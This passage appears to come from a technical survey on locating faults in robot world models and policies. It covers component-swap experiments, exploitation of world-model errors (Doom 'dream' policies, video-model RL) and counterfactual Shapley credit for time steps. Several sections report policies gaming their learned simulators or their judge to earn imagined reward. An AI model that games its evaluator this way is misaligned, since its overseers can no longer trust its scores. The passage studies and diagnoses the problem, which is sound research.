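| AoE, from images generated by Wan2.2 after retraining | 47.0% |

Since the decoder stayed the same, the rise from 0.3% to 47.0% came from retraining the video generator. The main fault was therefore in the predicted images. Decoding recorded images instead of replaying the actions lowered the score by 15 points, and replacing the recorded images with Wan2.2's original predictions lowered it by another 57.

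Bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the original failure. Zhao and colleagues generated 50 futures for each starting state, ran all of them from the same reset position, and counted a success if any one worked. This is equivalent to using a judge that always picks a working future if there is one, and the success rate was still only 4.6%.

They also measured how success declined from stage to stage in 300 runs, chosen because the gripper was visible and replaying the recorded actions succeeded. After the actions were converted to AoE's format and back, 98.0% of the runs still succeeded. Success was 93.7% when the actions were read from recorded images, and 91.3% when those images were first compressed and reconstructed, as a video generator does. It fell to 2.0% with generated images. An independent geometric method recovered working actions from 92.0% of the real futures but only 3.0% of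 the generated ones.

To check the other order of replacement, the researchers kept Wan2.2's images and changed the decoder. They used LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered lighting, cameras, layouts and instructions. The figures below leave out changes to the robot's starting position, which only AoE faced in this test:

| Decoder | Original predictions | Predictions after retraining | Recorded images |
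|---|---|---|---|
| AoE | 0.5% | about 33% | 47.0% |
| J-IDM | 1.8% | 26.8% | 55.5% |
| DreamGen's decoder | 0.9% | 30.8% | 54.8% |

The two alternative decoders had an advantage because they had trained on data from the test environments. Even so, replacing AoE with J-IDM gains only 1.3 points with the original predicted images, compared with 8.5 points with recorded images. A better decoder therefore helps little until the predicted images improve. Replacing the predicted images with recorded ones gains 46 to 54 points, depending on the decoder.

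The choice of decoder can matter much more after the retraining. In RoboTwin's harder setting, with randomised scenes, the AoE decoder succeeded 40.4% of the time using predictions from the retrained Wan2.2, and the J-IDM decoder 66.7%.

Where the fault lies also depends on the test conditions. When Zhao and colleagues added noise to the camera images in LIBERO-Plus, replaying the recorded actions worked 84% of the time, but the AoE decoder never succeeded, even with recorded images. The other two decoders succeeded in 0.9% and 3.6% of runs. With noisy images, replacing the predicted future with a real one would not help, because the decoder can't interpret either one.

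### Which part of the image was wrong

The researchers applied the same idea to regions of an image. In 200 short segments, they replaced one region of each generated frame with the matching region of the real frame. With nothing replaced, 1.5% of the segments led to success. Replacing the background raised this to 3.0%, replacing the gripper to 18.5%, and replacing the area where the gripper meets the object to 32.0%.

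In the reverse test, which altered real frames, shifting the gripper relative to the object by four pixels lowered success from 75.5% to 23.0%, while an edit of the same size in the background left it at 72.5%. People still judged 86% of the shifted videos plausible, so an engineer who watched them would probably miss the error. In a separate study with three raters per video, raters found about three quarters of the videos from the original generators plausible and thought about two thirds showed the task completed, but only 0.5% led to success when the robot carried out the decoded actions.

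These results locate the fault in the first stage, but Wan2.2 generates video from an instruction here, so that stage does part of the policy's job as well as the world model's. A recorded video of a successful run supplies both a good plan and accurate images. If the generated video showed the arm reaching for the wrong mug, replacing it with the recording would fix the failure even if the generator had predicted the result of that reach perfectly.

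The image repairs suggest that inaccuracy near the gripper accounts for much of the loss, since small shifts there are enough to ruin a good plan. But inserting an aligned region from the real image also corrects any mistake in the plan at that moment, so the repairs don't fully separate image errors from planning errors either.

### Repairing the suspect

A team without a perfect component can retrain the part it suspects and see whether the robot improves. *AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of which part to retrain for a simulated self-driving car. The car learns a world model and a policy on one task and then moves to another, where its performance may fall. At each step of further training, the system estimates whether the world model or the policy is the main cause of the drop and updates only that part.

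The theory uses two measures. The dynamics mismatch, $d_{\text{model}}$, is a limit on the average total variation between the true transitions and the model's predictions. The policy mismatch, $d_{\text{policy}}$, is the largest total variation, over all states, between the old policy and the best policy for the new task. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss in performance is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{2\gamma\Gamma\, d_{\text{model}} + \gamma^K e_{\text{state}}}{1-\gamma^K}}_{\text{world model}} \;+\; \underbrace{4\Gamma\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^K}\right) d_{\text{policy}}}_{\text{policy}}.$$

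Here $K$ is the number of steps the car looks ahead, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $e_{\text{state}}$ bounds the error in the predicted states, and $\Gamma$ depends on how sharply rewards and actions change from one state to the next.

A larger term in this bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $K = 10$ and a maximum reward of 1, each unit of policy mismatch adds about 16 times as much to the bound as a unit of dynamics mismatch, leaving aside $e_{\text{state}}$. A rule that compared the two halves of the bound would therefore tend to attribute failures to the policy, regardless of how each mismatch affected the car's driving. The policy mismatch also depends on the best policy for the new task, which the car hasn't learned yet, so a working system has to estimate the mismatch indirectly.

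Wang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. They report that choosing which part to update improved the share of routes completed and the time to collision, a measure of safety margin, compared with methods with a fixed update strategy and with supervised driving systems that receive no further training.

Wang and colleagues compare three strategies in their introductory example, where a car that has learned to turn right at a crossroads has to learn to turn left in similar traffic. They tried updating only the world model, updating only the policy, and alternating between the two. Performance dropped at first in all three cases, and it recovered fastest when they updated only the world model. They conclude that the world model was the main problem, because the car had to predict how vehicles approach from different directions.

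This reading is reasonable, but the result has other possible explanations. In the car with alternating updates, the world model receives half as many updates as in the model-only run, so that car may recover more slowly even if both parts need repair. Recovery speed also depends on how easy each part is to retrain. If the policy were the larger problem but took ten times as long to improve, updating the world model could still help sooner.

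### Why a successful repair isn't proof

Retraining a sound component can compensate for a fault in another. If the world model predicts the wrong position for a handle, retraining the arm's policy to correct for that error raises the success rate, even though the original policy responded correctly to the forecast it received. The improvement shows that changing the policy can prevent the failure, but it doesn't show that the policy was at fault.

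Zhao and colleagues saw a similar risk in their own field. A decoder trained on data from the test environment may learn to compensate for distorted images, making them seem better than they are. This risk was one reason to train AoE without the test tasks.

Their retraining of Wan2.2 had the opposite risk, because it used AoE as a teacher. For a predicted frame $\hat o$ and the recorded frame $o$, they added the loss

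$$\lVert f(o_t, \hat o) - f(o_t, o)\rVert^2 + \lVert f(o_t, \hat o) - v^\star\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is AoE's output for a pair of frames, $o_t$ is the current frame and $v^\star$ is the output that corresponds to the true action. The first term penalises a predicted frame if AoE reads a different action from it than from the recorded one. A generator could lower this loss by learning quirks that only AoE responds to, without drawing the gripper any better. The gains with the other two decoders, of 25 and 30 points, show that most of the improvement doesn't depend on AoE.

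A repair also involves extra training, which may help by itself. The researchers checked this with FastWAM, a world-action model that predicts video only during training. On tasks it had not trained on, FastWAM succeeded 11.2% of the time. Using the additional computing for more of its ordinary training raised this to 11.5%, while adding the new loss raised it to 23.6%. The run with more ordinary training serves as a control, and any team that uses a repair as evidence needs a similar one.

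But FastWAM also shows how hard it is to tell which part was repaired when one network both predicts video and chooses actions. Since it generates no images while the robot is running, better images can't have guided its actions directly. The new loss changed features that the video and action parts share. The improvement shows that those features had been missing something useful for control, but the fault could have been in predicting the future, choosing the action, or reading the current image.

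A failed repair is also weak evidence that the original component was fine. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of AoE on different amounts of data and used each as a teacher for another world-action model, LingBot-VA. When the teacher was trained on less than about 3,500 hours of data, the new loss made LingBot-VA worse than no repair. When the teacher was trained on the full dataset, the loss raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 35.1% to 47.2%. A team that had tried only the weaker teachers might have wrongly concluded that LingBot-VA's predictions were fine.

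### When the real world can't be the model

To use the real world as its model, a planner would have to try many action sequences from the same state, returning to that state after each one. Comparing 1,000 sequences of ten steps takes 10,000 steps per decision. At ten steps a second, a real arm would take nearly 17 minutes, and someone would have to put the arm and the mug back in exactly the same position 1,000 times.

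The oracle is therefore usually a hand-built simulator, and the robot usually acts in the same simulator. *World-in-World*, the driving tests and the AoE experiments all used this setup. Zhao and colleagues note that evaluating AoE on a real robot would raise additional safety concerns.

A team with a real arm can still use a physics engine as the planner's model and carry out the chosen actions on the real counter. If the success rate rises, the learned model was limiting this planner's performance. If it doesn't rise, the result is inconclusive, since the engine may be wrong about the mug's weight or the friction of the gripper's pads. The engine also needs the mug's shape and position as numbers, and any error in those estimates will make its predictions worse.

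For a cascaded system, a recording can serve as the oracle. The team records a person steering the arm to a successful grasp, returns the mug and arm to their starting positions, and gives the action decoder the recorded video instead of the generated one. If the arm now picks up the mug repeatedly, the generated video was at fault. If it still misses, the decoder or the hardware has a problem that better predictions alone won't solve.

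## Policies that exploit errors in their world model

When the kitchen arm's planner compares thousands of reaches inside a learned world model, it may choose one that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Training a policy inside the model can have the same result. This model exploitation is the clearest case of interaction, because an error that does little harm on its own becomes harmful once an optimiser selects for high scores.

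### Why selection favours errors

Suppose every available reach would succeed 50% of the time on the real counter. The world model's predictions are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The planner's choice then looks better the more reaches it compares:

| Reaches compared | Predicted success of the best one | Its real success |
|---|---|---|
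| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 50% |

The world model is equally accurate in every row. The gap grows because the planner picks the highest prediction, which is usually a large overestimate.

Uneven errors make this worse. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 reaches resemble the training data and have prediction errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the other 10 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 20. The average size of the error is less than 2 points. But the best-looking unfamiliar reach is overestimated by about 31 points, compared with 6 or 7 for the best-looking familiar one, so the planner picks an unfamiliar reach about 99% of the time. The errors that determine its choice would barely affect the results of a test on recorded data.

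A search can also exploit the model's errors and still find a better reach. If the true success rates and the errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reach with the highest predicted success rate out of 1,000 is predicted to succeed 73% of the time and actually succeeds 61% of the time.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some risk of this kind is nearly unavoidable. It defines a world model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. If policies can vary continuously, for example in how often the arm reaches from the left, every imperfect model reverses at least one pair, unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies have the same return. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the risk.

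The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and the reversed policies may differ by a trivial amount. A second result therefore limits the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest transition error in total variation. The model and reality can't favour opposite policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, provided that the effective planning horizon is at most

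$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a 1% transition error and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If the team tolerates reversals of only 0.1, the safe horizon falls below 4 steps.

### A shooting game inside a dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the first well-known demonstration of a policy exploiting errors in its world model, although related warnings in control theory go back to the 1990s. In the task, taken from the video game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

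Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a world model on them. One network compressed each image into a short code, and another predicted the next code and whether the player would die. A small policy with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely on these predictions, which the researchers call a dream.

In early trials, the policy found movements that stopped the monsters in the dream from firing during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the actual game. The policy received the prediction network's internal state as well as the image code, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the dream directly.

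The network predicts a range of possible next codes, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the dream picks among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 actual games:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
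| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the dream is almost deterministic and never switches from a scene without fireballs to one with them, so the monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Nearly every policy therefore gets a near-perfect score, and training doesn't favor policies that dodge. In the actual game, the resulting policy does about as badly as random actions.

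A policy doesn't have to exploit this simulator error, because even an untrained one would survive in such a dream. Making fireballs vanish is exploitation, because the optimiser had to find the particular movements that do it. Both produce a high imagined score and a low real one, so the transfer gap alone doesn't distinguish them.

Raising the temperature makes the fireballs less predictable and the policy's tricks less reliable. At 1.15 the dream is harder than the actual game, so the policy scores higher in the game. The gap between the two scores is smallest at 1.30, but that policy survives for about a third less time in the game than the one trained at 1.15.

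### What the remedies reveal about the cause

If a policy failed because it exploited errors in its world model, making those errors harder to exploit should improve its performance on the real robot. Each remedy therefore also tests the diagnosis, though none can isolate exploitation as the cause.

One remedy is to start each imagined rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps, before the policy can move far into states where the model is wrong. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) reports that short rollouts, combined with an ensemble of models, were enough to prevent exploitation. But short rollouts also limit ordinary compounding error, so an improvement doesn't show whether the problem was exploitation or compounding error. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) objects that a fixed length ignores how the model's accuracy varies between states, and proposes continuing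 a rollout only while it stays in states where the model is accurate enough.

Another remedy lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common way to estimate $u$ is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. In the example with 10 unfamiliar reaches, subtracting twice the standard deviation costs a familiar reach 4 points and an unfamiliar one 40. The planner then picks a familiar reach about 84% of the time, up from about 1%.

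*MOPO* (2020) proves that a policy trained this way can do as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small. The guarantee depends on a sound estimate of that uncertainty. If every model in the ensemble was trained only on successful grasps, they may all predict a success that won't happen. The penalty also rules out an unfamiliar reach even when it is better. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same idea to real robots.

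The success of an uncertainty penalty doesn't prove that the policy had been exploiting errors in the learned dynamics. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones in methods that use such penalties and learn from a fixed dataset. This left no errors to exploit, and the penalties were zero because a perfect model has no uncertainty. Scores still fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets from simulated running, hopping and walking tasks. In one walking task, the score dropped from 87.7 to 7.2.

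Sims and colleagues attribute the collapse to the short rollouts. Some states can appear only at the last step of a rollout, so the learner uses estimates of their value but never tries the actions there that would correct those estimates. Training then steers the policy towards the states with the most inflated estimates. In a small artificial world, correcting the estimates for 0.4% of the states solved the problem. The uncertainty penalties had apparently helped by keeping policies away from such states, which tend to lie far from the data.

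For the walking task, the world model's effect $W$ is $7.2 - 87.7 = -80.5$ points. The learned model's errors triggered a penalty that hid a fault in the training method, which makes the errors look like a large benefit.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy together on one objective, to address the objective mismatch between accurate prediction and good control. For each imagined step, the policy receives

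$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s,a)} + \text{constant},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the next state $s'$ in reality and in the model. If the model gives a grip a 90% chance of holding and the true chance is 60%, each imagined grip costs $\log(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$. An outcome that almost never happens in reality costs far more. The true probabilities are unknown, so a classifier that learns to tell real steps from imagined ones estimates the ratio.

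Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model and policy, the total of these rewards never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's real return if the classifier is optimal. A policy therefore can't exploit the model to score higher than its real performance allows.

The method also changes what counts as a fault. The model that maximises the objective is optimistic by design, and the penalty compensates for this. For example, if a firm grip has a return of 1 and a slip has a return of 0.1, the model predicts a 94% chance that the grip will hold when the true chance is 60%. An engineer who tested the model by replay would report this optimism as a simulator error, even though it is part of the training method. Because the policy and the model change together, the engineer also couldn't tell from an improvement which one had been at fault.

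### Robots trained inside video world models

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a vision-language-action policy inside a video world model, with GPT-4o judging whether each imagined run succeeded. They then tested it on a real arm, normally with 50 trials per task, and compared it with a policy trained only on demonstrations and one trained further in a hand-built simulator:

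| Task | Demonstrations only | Hand-built simulator | Video world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The gains on the eggplant tasks are too large to be chance, so if the policy exploited errors in the world model, this didn't cancel the benefit of training. The comparison with the hand-built simulator is less clear, because the policy trained there received partial rewards instead of a single judgment of the whole run.

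Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics", but they don't measure how often this happened. Adding distracting objects, new instructions or more tasks to the training raised success from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but they measured success in the same world model they had used for training, where a policy that had become better at exploiting the model's errors would also have scored higher.

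Their training method can amplify a single false success. It runs the policy eight times from the same start, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one run in eight appears to succeed, it gets a weight of about +2.5 and each of the others gets about −0.35. The update then strongly favours the actions in that run, even if the success was an error in the video. The method also discards groups in which every run gets the same reward. On a task the policy can't yet do, this removes the groups correctly scored as eight failures, so only groups containing a false success affect training.

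Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, looked for exploitation during training by plotting the policy's success rate in the world model alongside its success rate in the LIBERO simulator, their reference environment. The success rate in the world model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. They then collected runs from the improved policy, retrained the world model on them and continued training. After that, the two curves agreed better.

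A comparison of training data supports their explanation that the policy had moved outside the world model's training data. When the world model was trained on 1,500 runs from the original policy, the final policy succeeded 75.8% of the time on two sets of LIBERO tasks. Adding 1,000 more runs from the original policy raised this to 77.5%, and adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

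On real robots, Jiang and colleagues' method raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise Piper arm, with 90 trials per policy on each. WMPO, an earlier method that treats the world model as an ordinary simulator, reached 64.5% and 18.9%. WMPO's gain on the Piper was only three extra successes in 90 trials, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues also start some imagined runs close to the point where the policy usually fails, so that the world model has fewer steps in which to make errors. Without these starts, success in LIBERO fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

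*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also feeds the improved policy's runs back into the world model, and reports that real-world success on two tasks rose by 36.7% and 26.6% after two rounds. It identifies near misses as a particular weakness of video models. With the kitchen arm, such a model would reward a grip that closes just beside the handle.

*HaWMPO* (2026) tries to detect the errors directly. A separate model checks each imagined run for signs of hallucination, such as inconsistent depth or an arm that strays from its expected path, and runs that show more of these signs count for less in training. The method outperformed its baselines in LIBERO. However, people chose the signs by hand, so a policy could still exploit errors that produce none of them.

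### Four checks for exploitation

A policy may also fail because it had too little training or its network is too small. Four checks help separate exploitation from these ordinary policy errors.

Testing the policy on the robot at several points in training shows whether imagined and real return diverge. An undertrained policy should do badly in both settings, whereas a policy that exploits the world model's errors keeps improving only in the world model. Other faults can also cause divergence. For example, the policy may have learned to produce videos that the judge wrongly scores as successes, even if the world model's dynamics are accurate. People can rule out some judging errors by rescoring a sample of the imagined successes. Real tests are slow and noisy. With 50 runs at each of two points in training, the change in real success rate has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

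The team can also check whether the world model's error is higher on the states the trained policy visits than on the training data. A higher error is weak evidence of exploitation by itself, because any new behaviour takes the policy into less familiar states. The direction of the errors is more informative. If the policy has merely reached unfamiliar states, the model should overestimate how well the robot will do about as often as it underestimates it, unless it was biased from the start. Exploitation produces mostly overestimates. An average over the whole run can still hide a single decisive error at the moment of contact.

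A third check is to run the policy in another world model trained on different data. An exploit that depends on the first model's errors should fail there. The second model may simply be worse, so the team also has to run the policy from before training in both models. Suppose training raises success from 50% to 81% in the first model, but only from 40% to 42% in the second. Most of the apparent gain then depends on the first model. The check will miss an exploit if both models share the error behind it, which is likely when both learned mainly from successful demonstrations.

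Finally, the team can rerun the same training algorithm with better dynamics. If the new policy succeeds, the old dynamics were limiting it. That doesn't show that the old policy exploited them, because they may have been misleading for every policy, like the dream in which monsters never fire. If the new policy still fails, the original model may also have been at fault. Sims and colleagues' walking policies failed with perfect dynamics because better predictions exposed a fault in the training method. For a real arm, the better dynamics usually come from a hand-built simulator, whose errors a policy can also exploit.

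### Whose error is it?

One view is that the world model is at fault. The policy did what it was trained to do, which was to maximise return, and a perfect model would have had no errors to exploit. The formula for $W$ is consistent with this view when the procedure held fixed is the whole of training, because it then attributes to the model all the return that would have been gained with the true dynamics.

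The opposing view is that every learned model has errors, so the mistake is to search it as if it had none. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent in a world model as optimising "against the quirks of a neural network". Jiang and colleagues likewise argue that the main problem is reliability rather than modelling, and much of their method controls how training uses the model.

Invented success rates for the arm show why both views can seem right:

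| | Learned model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Search 10 familiar reaches | 60% | 62% |
| Search 1,000 reaches of every kind | 45% | 90% |

Replacing the learned model gains 45 points with the wide search but only 2 with the narrow one, so the first result suggests that the model is at fault and the second that the search is. Narrowing the search would gain 15 points immediately without new data, but it gives up the chance of reaching 90%. The team can choose between these repairs by comparing what each requires and gives up, without deciding which component caused the error. There is no such choice in the dream where monsters never fire, because no change to the policy's training alone could have taught it to dodge.

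## Tracing a performance gap to single time steps

A team may know that its world model lowers the arm's success rate by 30 points without knowing which predictions to repair. The model may be slightly wrong at all twenty steps of a reach, while only one or two of those errors determine whether the gripper reaches the handle. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026), Li, Lee and colleagues describe a way to find those errors. They start from one recorded run in which a policy scored lower than its world model predicted, then identify the steps that caused the shortfall. A step caused some of it if the run would have scored higher had the real world matched the model's prediction at that step.

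### Hybrid rollouts

To test a set of steps, the method builds a hybrid rollout. It copies the recording up to the first step in the set, where the world model supplies the next state and the reward. If the new state differs from the recorded one, the policy chooses new actions, because the recorded actions were chosen for other states. If the rollout later returns to a recorded state, the method resumes copying until the next step in the set.

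Suppose the real arm stops a centimetre short at step 3, while the world model predicts the full movement. In the hybrid rollout, the arm moves the full distance and the policy continues from there. If the gripper then picks up the mug, the shortfall at step 3 helped cause the miss, even though the gripper didn't close until step 12.

Let $Y$ be the return of the recorded run and $Y_Z$ the return of the hybrid rollout in which the steps in the set $Z$ follow the world model. The return recovered is

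$$f(Z) = Y_Z - Y.$$

(Li and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the signs.)

### Dividing the loss among the steps

Testing one step at a time can mislead a team, just as testing one component at a time can. Suppose the task gives partial credit, and a two-step run scored 10 points less than the world model predicted. At step 1 the arm stopped short of the handle, and at step 2 the mug was more slippery than predicted. Correcting step 1 alone recovers 4 points, because the gripper reaches the handle but the mug slips. Correcting step 2 alone recovers nothing, because the gripper still misses the handle. Correcting both recovers all 10 points.

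Li and colleagues divide the loss with Shapley values, treating the time steps as the players:

| Order of correction | Step 1 adds | Step 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (the credit) | 7 | 3 |

Step 2 gets 3 points of credit although correcting it alone gains nothing. For a run of $T$ steps, the credit of step $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big],$$

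where the sum covers every set of steps that leaves out $t$. A run of twenty steps has about a million such combinations in all, and each needs its own hybrid rollout. Sampling some of them reduces the work, but with hundreds of steps the estimates become too noisy to rank the steps.

### Searching by halves

Li and colleagues avoid most of this work by assuming that only a few steps matter. Their recursive algorithm:

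1. splits the run into two blocks and treats each block as one player, so that either all its steps follow the world model or none do;
2. estimates the credit of each block;
3. discards any block whose credit per step is below a threshold;
4. splits the remaining blocks in two and repeats the process until each block is a single step.

Suppose one step in a run of 100 is responsible for the gap. Each round splits the remaining steps into two blocks and tests their four combinations, using one rollout for each. Seven rounds of halving are enough to isolate a single step, so the search takes 28 rollouts. A run of a million steps needs only 20 rounds.

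The number of rollouts needed rises much faster with the number of responsible steps. Li and colleagues put it on the order of $2^K \log T$ for $K$ responsible steps. If two responsible steps lie far apart, each split leaves up to four blocks to compare, which have 16 combinations. With ten such steps, a split can leave 20 blocks, which have about a million combinations. In the experiments, the algorithm tried every combination if there were at most 100 and otherwise sampled 100. Its estimates would therefore become noisy again in a run with many harmful errors.

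The proof that the search finds every responsible step assumes that grouping steps into a block hardly changes their total credit. Suppose errors at three steps lower the arm's score by 9 points, and it regains none of them until the team corrects all three errors. Each step then gets 3 points of credit. But if two of the steps share a block, the block and the remaining step get 4.5 points each, so the pair's total credit falls from 6 points to 4.5. For a run of 1,750 steps, the proof requires such changes to stay below about 0.1% of the smallest responsible step's credit.

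The proof also assumes that all the responsible errors push the score in the same direction. If one error lowers the arm's score by 5 points and another in the same block raises it by 5, correcting the whole block leaves the score unchanged, and the search discards both. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare, because a world model's errors usually lower the score of a policy optimised for that model. As a precaution, they suggest a second search that uses the absolute size of each change in score. That wouldn't help in this example, because the change from correcting the whole block is still zero.

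### Blackouts in Pong

The experiments used an unaltered video game in place of a learned world model and a copy with planted faults in place of the real world. "Correcting" a step therefore meant removing a fault from the altered copy.

In Pong, a trained policy won with the full 21 points in the ordinary game but scored only 15 when random blackouts hid the screen. Two of the 15 blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the entire six-point drop. The effect of the one at step 536 didn't show in the score until 64 steps later. Elsewhere, the paper counts ten blackouts in what appears to be the same run.

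To score the method, the researchers removed the blackouts it ranked highest, replayed the game and measured how much of the lost score came back. They compared it with a flat version, which calculates the same Shapley values but treats every step as a separate player from the start:

| Steps in the run | Recursive: gap explained | Recursive: rollouts needed | Flat: gap explained | Flat: rollouts needed |
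|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 28 | 100% | 750 |
| 300 | 100% | 34 | 100% | 4,200 |
| 500 | 100% | 132 | 10% | over 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 148 | 0% | over 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 156 | 0% | over 5,000 |

The recursive method's 100% is partly a result of how the test was designed. The researchers didn't know in advance how many blackouts were responsible, so they removed blackouts in the order the recursive method ranked them until the full score was restored. They then gave the other methods the same number of removals. A worse ranking from the recursive method would have lengthened its list without lowering its percentage. The shortness of the lists is more informative. Removing one blackout out of 10 or 20 was enough in the four shorter runs, and two out of 20 in the longest.

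The experiment also used only one game, with a fixed set of blackouts, for each length. The ten repetitions changed only which combinations the methods sampled, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between games. In the runs of 500 steps or more, the recursive method assigned a little credit to a step without a blackout, though correcting that step didn't improve the score.

### Poisoned coins and a million steps

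In CoinRun, another video game, a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Li and colleagues made one version in which collecting the coin subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10, without changing how the game looked. In another, wind cut short 70% of the jumps. The recursive method explained the whole gap in both versions at every length from 100 to 1,000 steps, using 28 to 276 rollouts. With up to 5,000 rollouts, the flat version of the method explained none of the gap in the longest run with the coin penalty and 20% in the longest run with wind. The researchers report that repairing two of ten shortened jumps in that windy run restored the full score, although a caption gives the number of responsible steps as nine.

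Tests on longer runs used a five-by-five grid world, where a hand-written policy walks in circles before going to the goal. In these tests, 0.1 points were subtracted at one, two or five random steps. The method found every penalty in runs of up to a million steps, and a run 10,000 times longer needed less than five times as many rollouts.

This experiment shows that the search can handle long runs, but not that it can trace delayed consequences. The penalties never changed where the character went, so an engineer could have found them by comparing the rewards in the two versions step by step. The number of rollouts also understates the computation required, because each rollout of a million-step run can take up to a million steps.

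### What happens after a corrected step

The paper is inconsistent about what determines the next state once a hybrid rollout leaves the recorded path. The formula that defines the hybrid rollout uses the world model, but the appendix on the experiments uses the reference environment. The pseudocode doesn't specify which of the two its transition function belongs to, and the appendix on limitations doesn't address the question.

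The pseudocode also replaces actions rather than dynamics at the chosen steps, perhaps because the researchers adapted it from a related method. In CoinRun, the policy always takes the same action in the same state, so this procedure would never change the reward for a poisoned coin. The researchers must therefore have run a different procedure from the one they published.

If the world model determines the rest of the run, the test relies on the model it is meant to check. Suppose the model predicts a successful grasp whatever the arm does. As long as there is any difference between its prediction and the recording, correcting any step makes the world model simulate the rest of the run, and the simulated run succeeds. All twenty steps then get 5 points of credit each, including the harmless ones.

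A real arm would also almost never return to exactly the recorded state. The run would therefore stay in the world model from the first corrected step to the end, and correcting later steps would make no difference. The credits would then no longer show how separate errors combine.

If the real world determines the rest of the run, the evidence is better but harder to collect. The researchers could save and restore the exact state of each game, but a robot team would have to put the arm and the mug into the state that the world model predicted, and in that state the mug might be halfway through a fall.

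Random variation between runs makes the work harder still. In Pong, the policy always took the same action for the same image and repeated searches gave identical results, so the researchers could set the threshold for discarding a block at $10^{-10}$. With a real arm, even a harmless block would seldom get an estimated credit so close to zero. Finding the one responsible step in a twenty-step reach takes five rounds of four combinations. Estimating each combination's success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points may take 100 runs, or 2,000 runs in all.

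### What the credits leave out

A step's credit comes from a hybrid rollout, which makes reality match the world model at that step, so it doesn't measure the gain from repairing the model to match reality. Suppose the policy has learned to nudge the mug because, in its world model, a nudged mug hops into the gripper. The run would succeed if real mugs did the same, so the nudge step gets full credit. Repairing the model removes the false hop, but whether the arm then succeeds depends on what the policy learns to do instead.

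The method also holds the policy fixed and divides up only the transfer gap, so it assigns no credit for a weakness that appears equally in the world model and on the counter. The arm that always reaches from the left misses just as its world model predicts, so the gap and all the credits are zero, whichever component is at fault. The policy may therefore still be at fault when the method finds harmful steps, and the world model may be at fault even when the method finds none.

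### Treating actions as the players

A companion method, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), examines the policy's actions instead. It replaces chosen actions in a recorded run with a baseline policy's and leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. Each action's credit is its Shapley share of the difference in return between the recorded run and a run of the baseline policy.

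The method is designed for training, so that a policy learns from the actions that affected the reward. In one test environment, the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the luck branch a coin toss decides. The method correctly gives the last action no credit on the luck branch, even when the coin toss is won. In a 100-step version with noisy rewards, policies trained on these credits learned to choose the skill branch more reliably than policies trained with the ten other methods tested.

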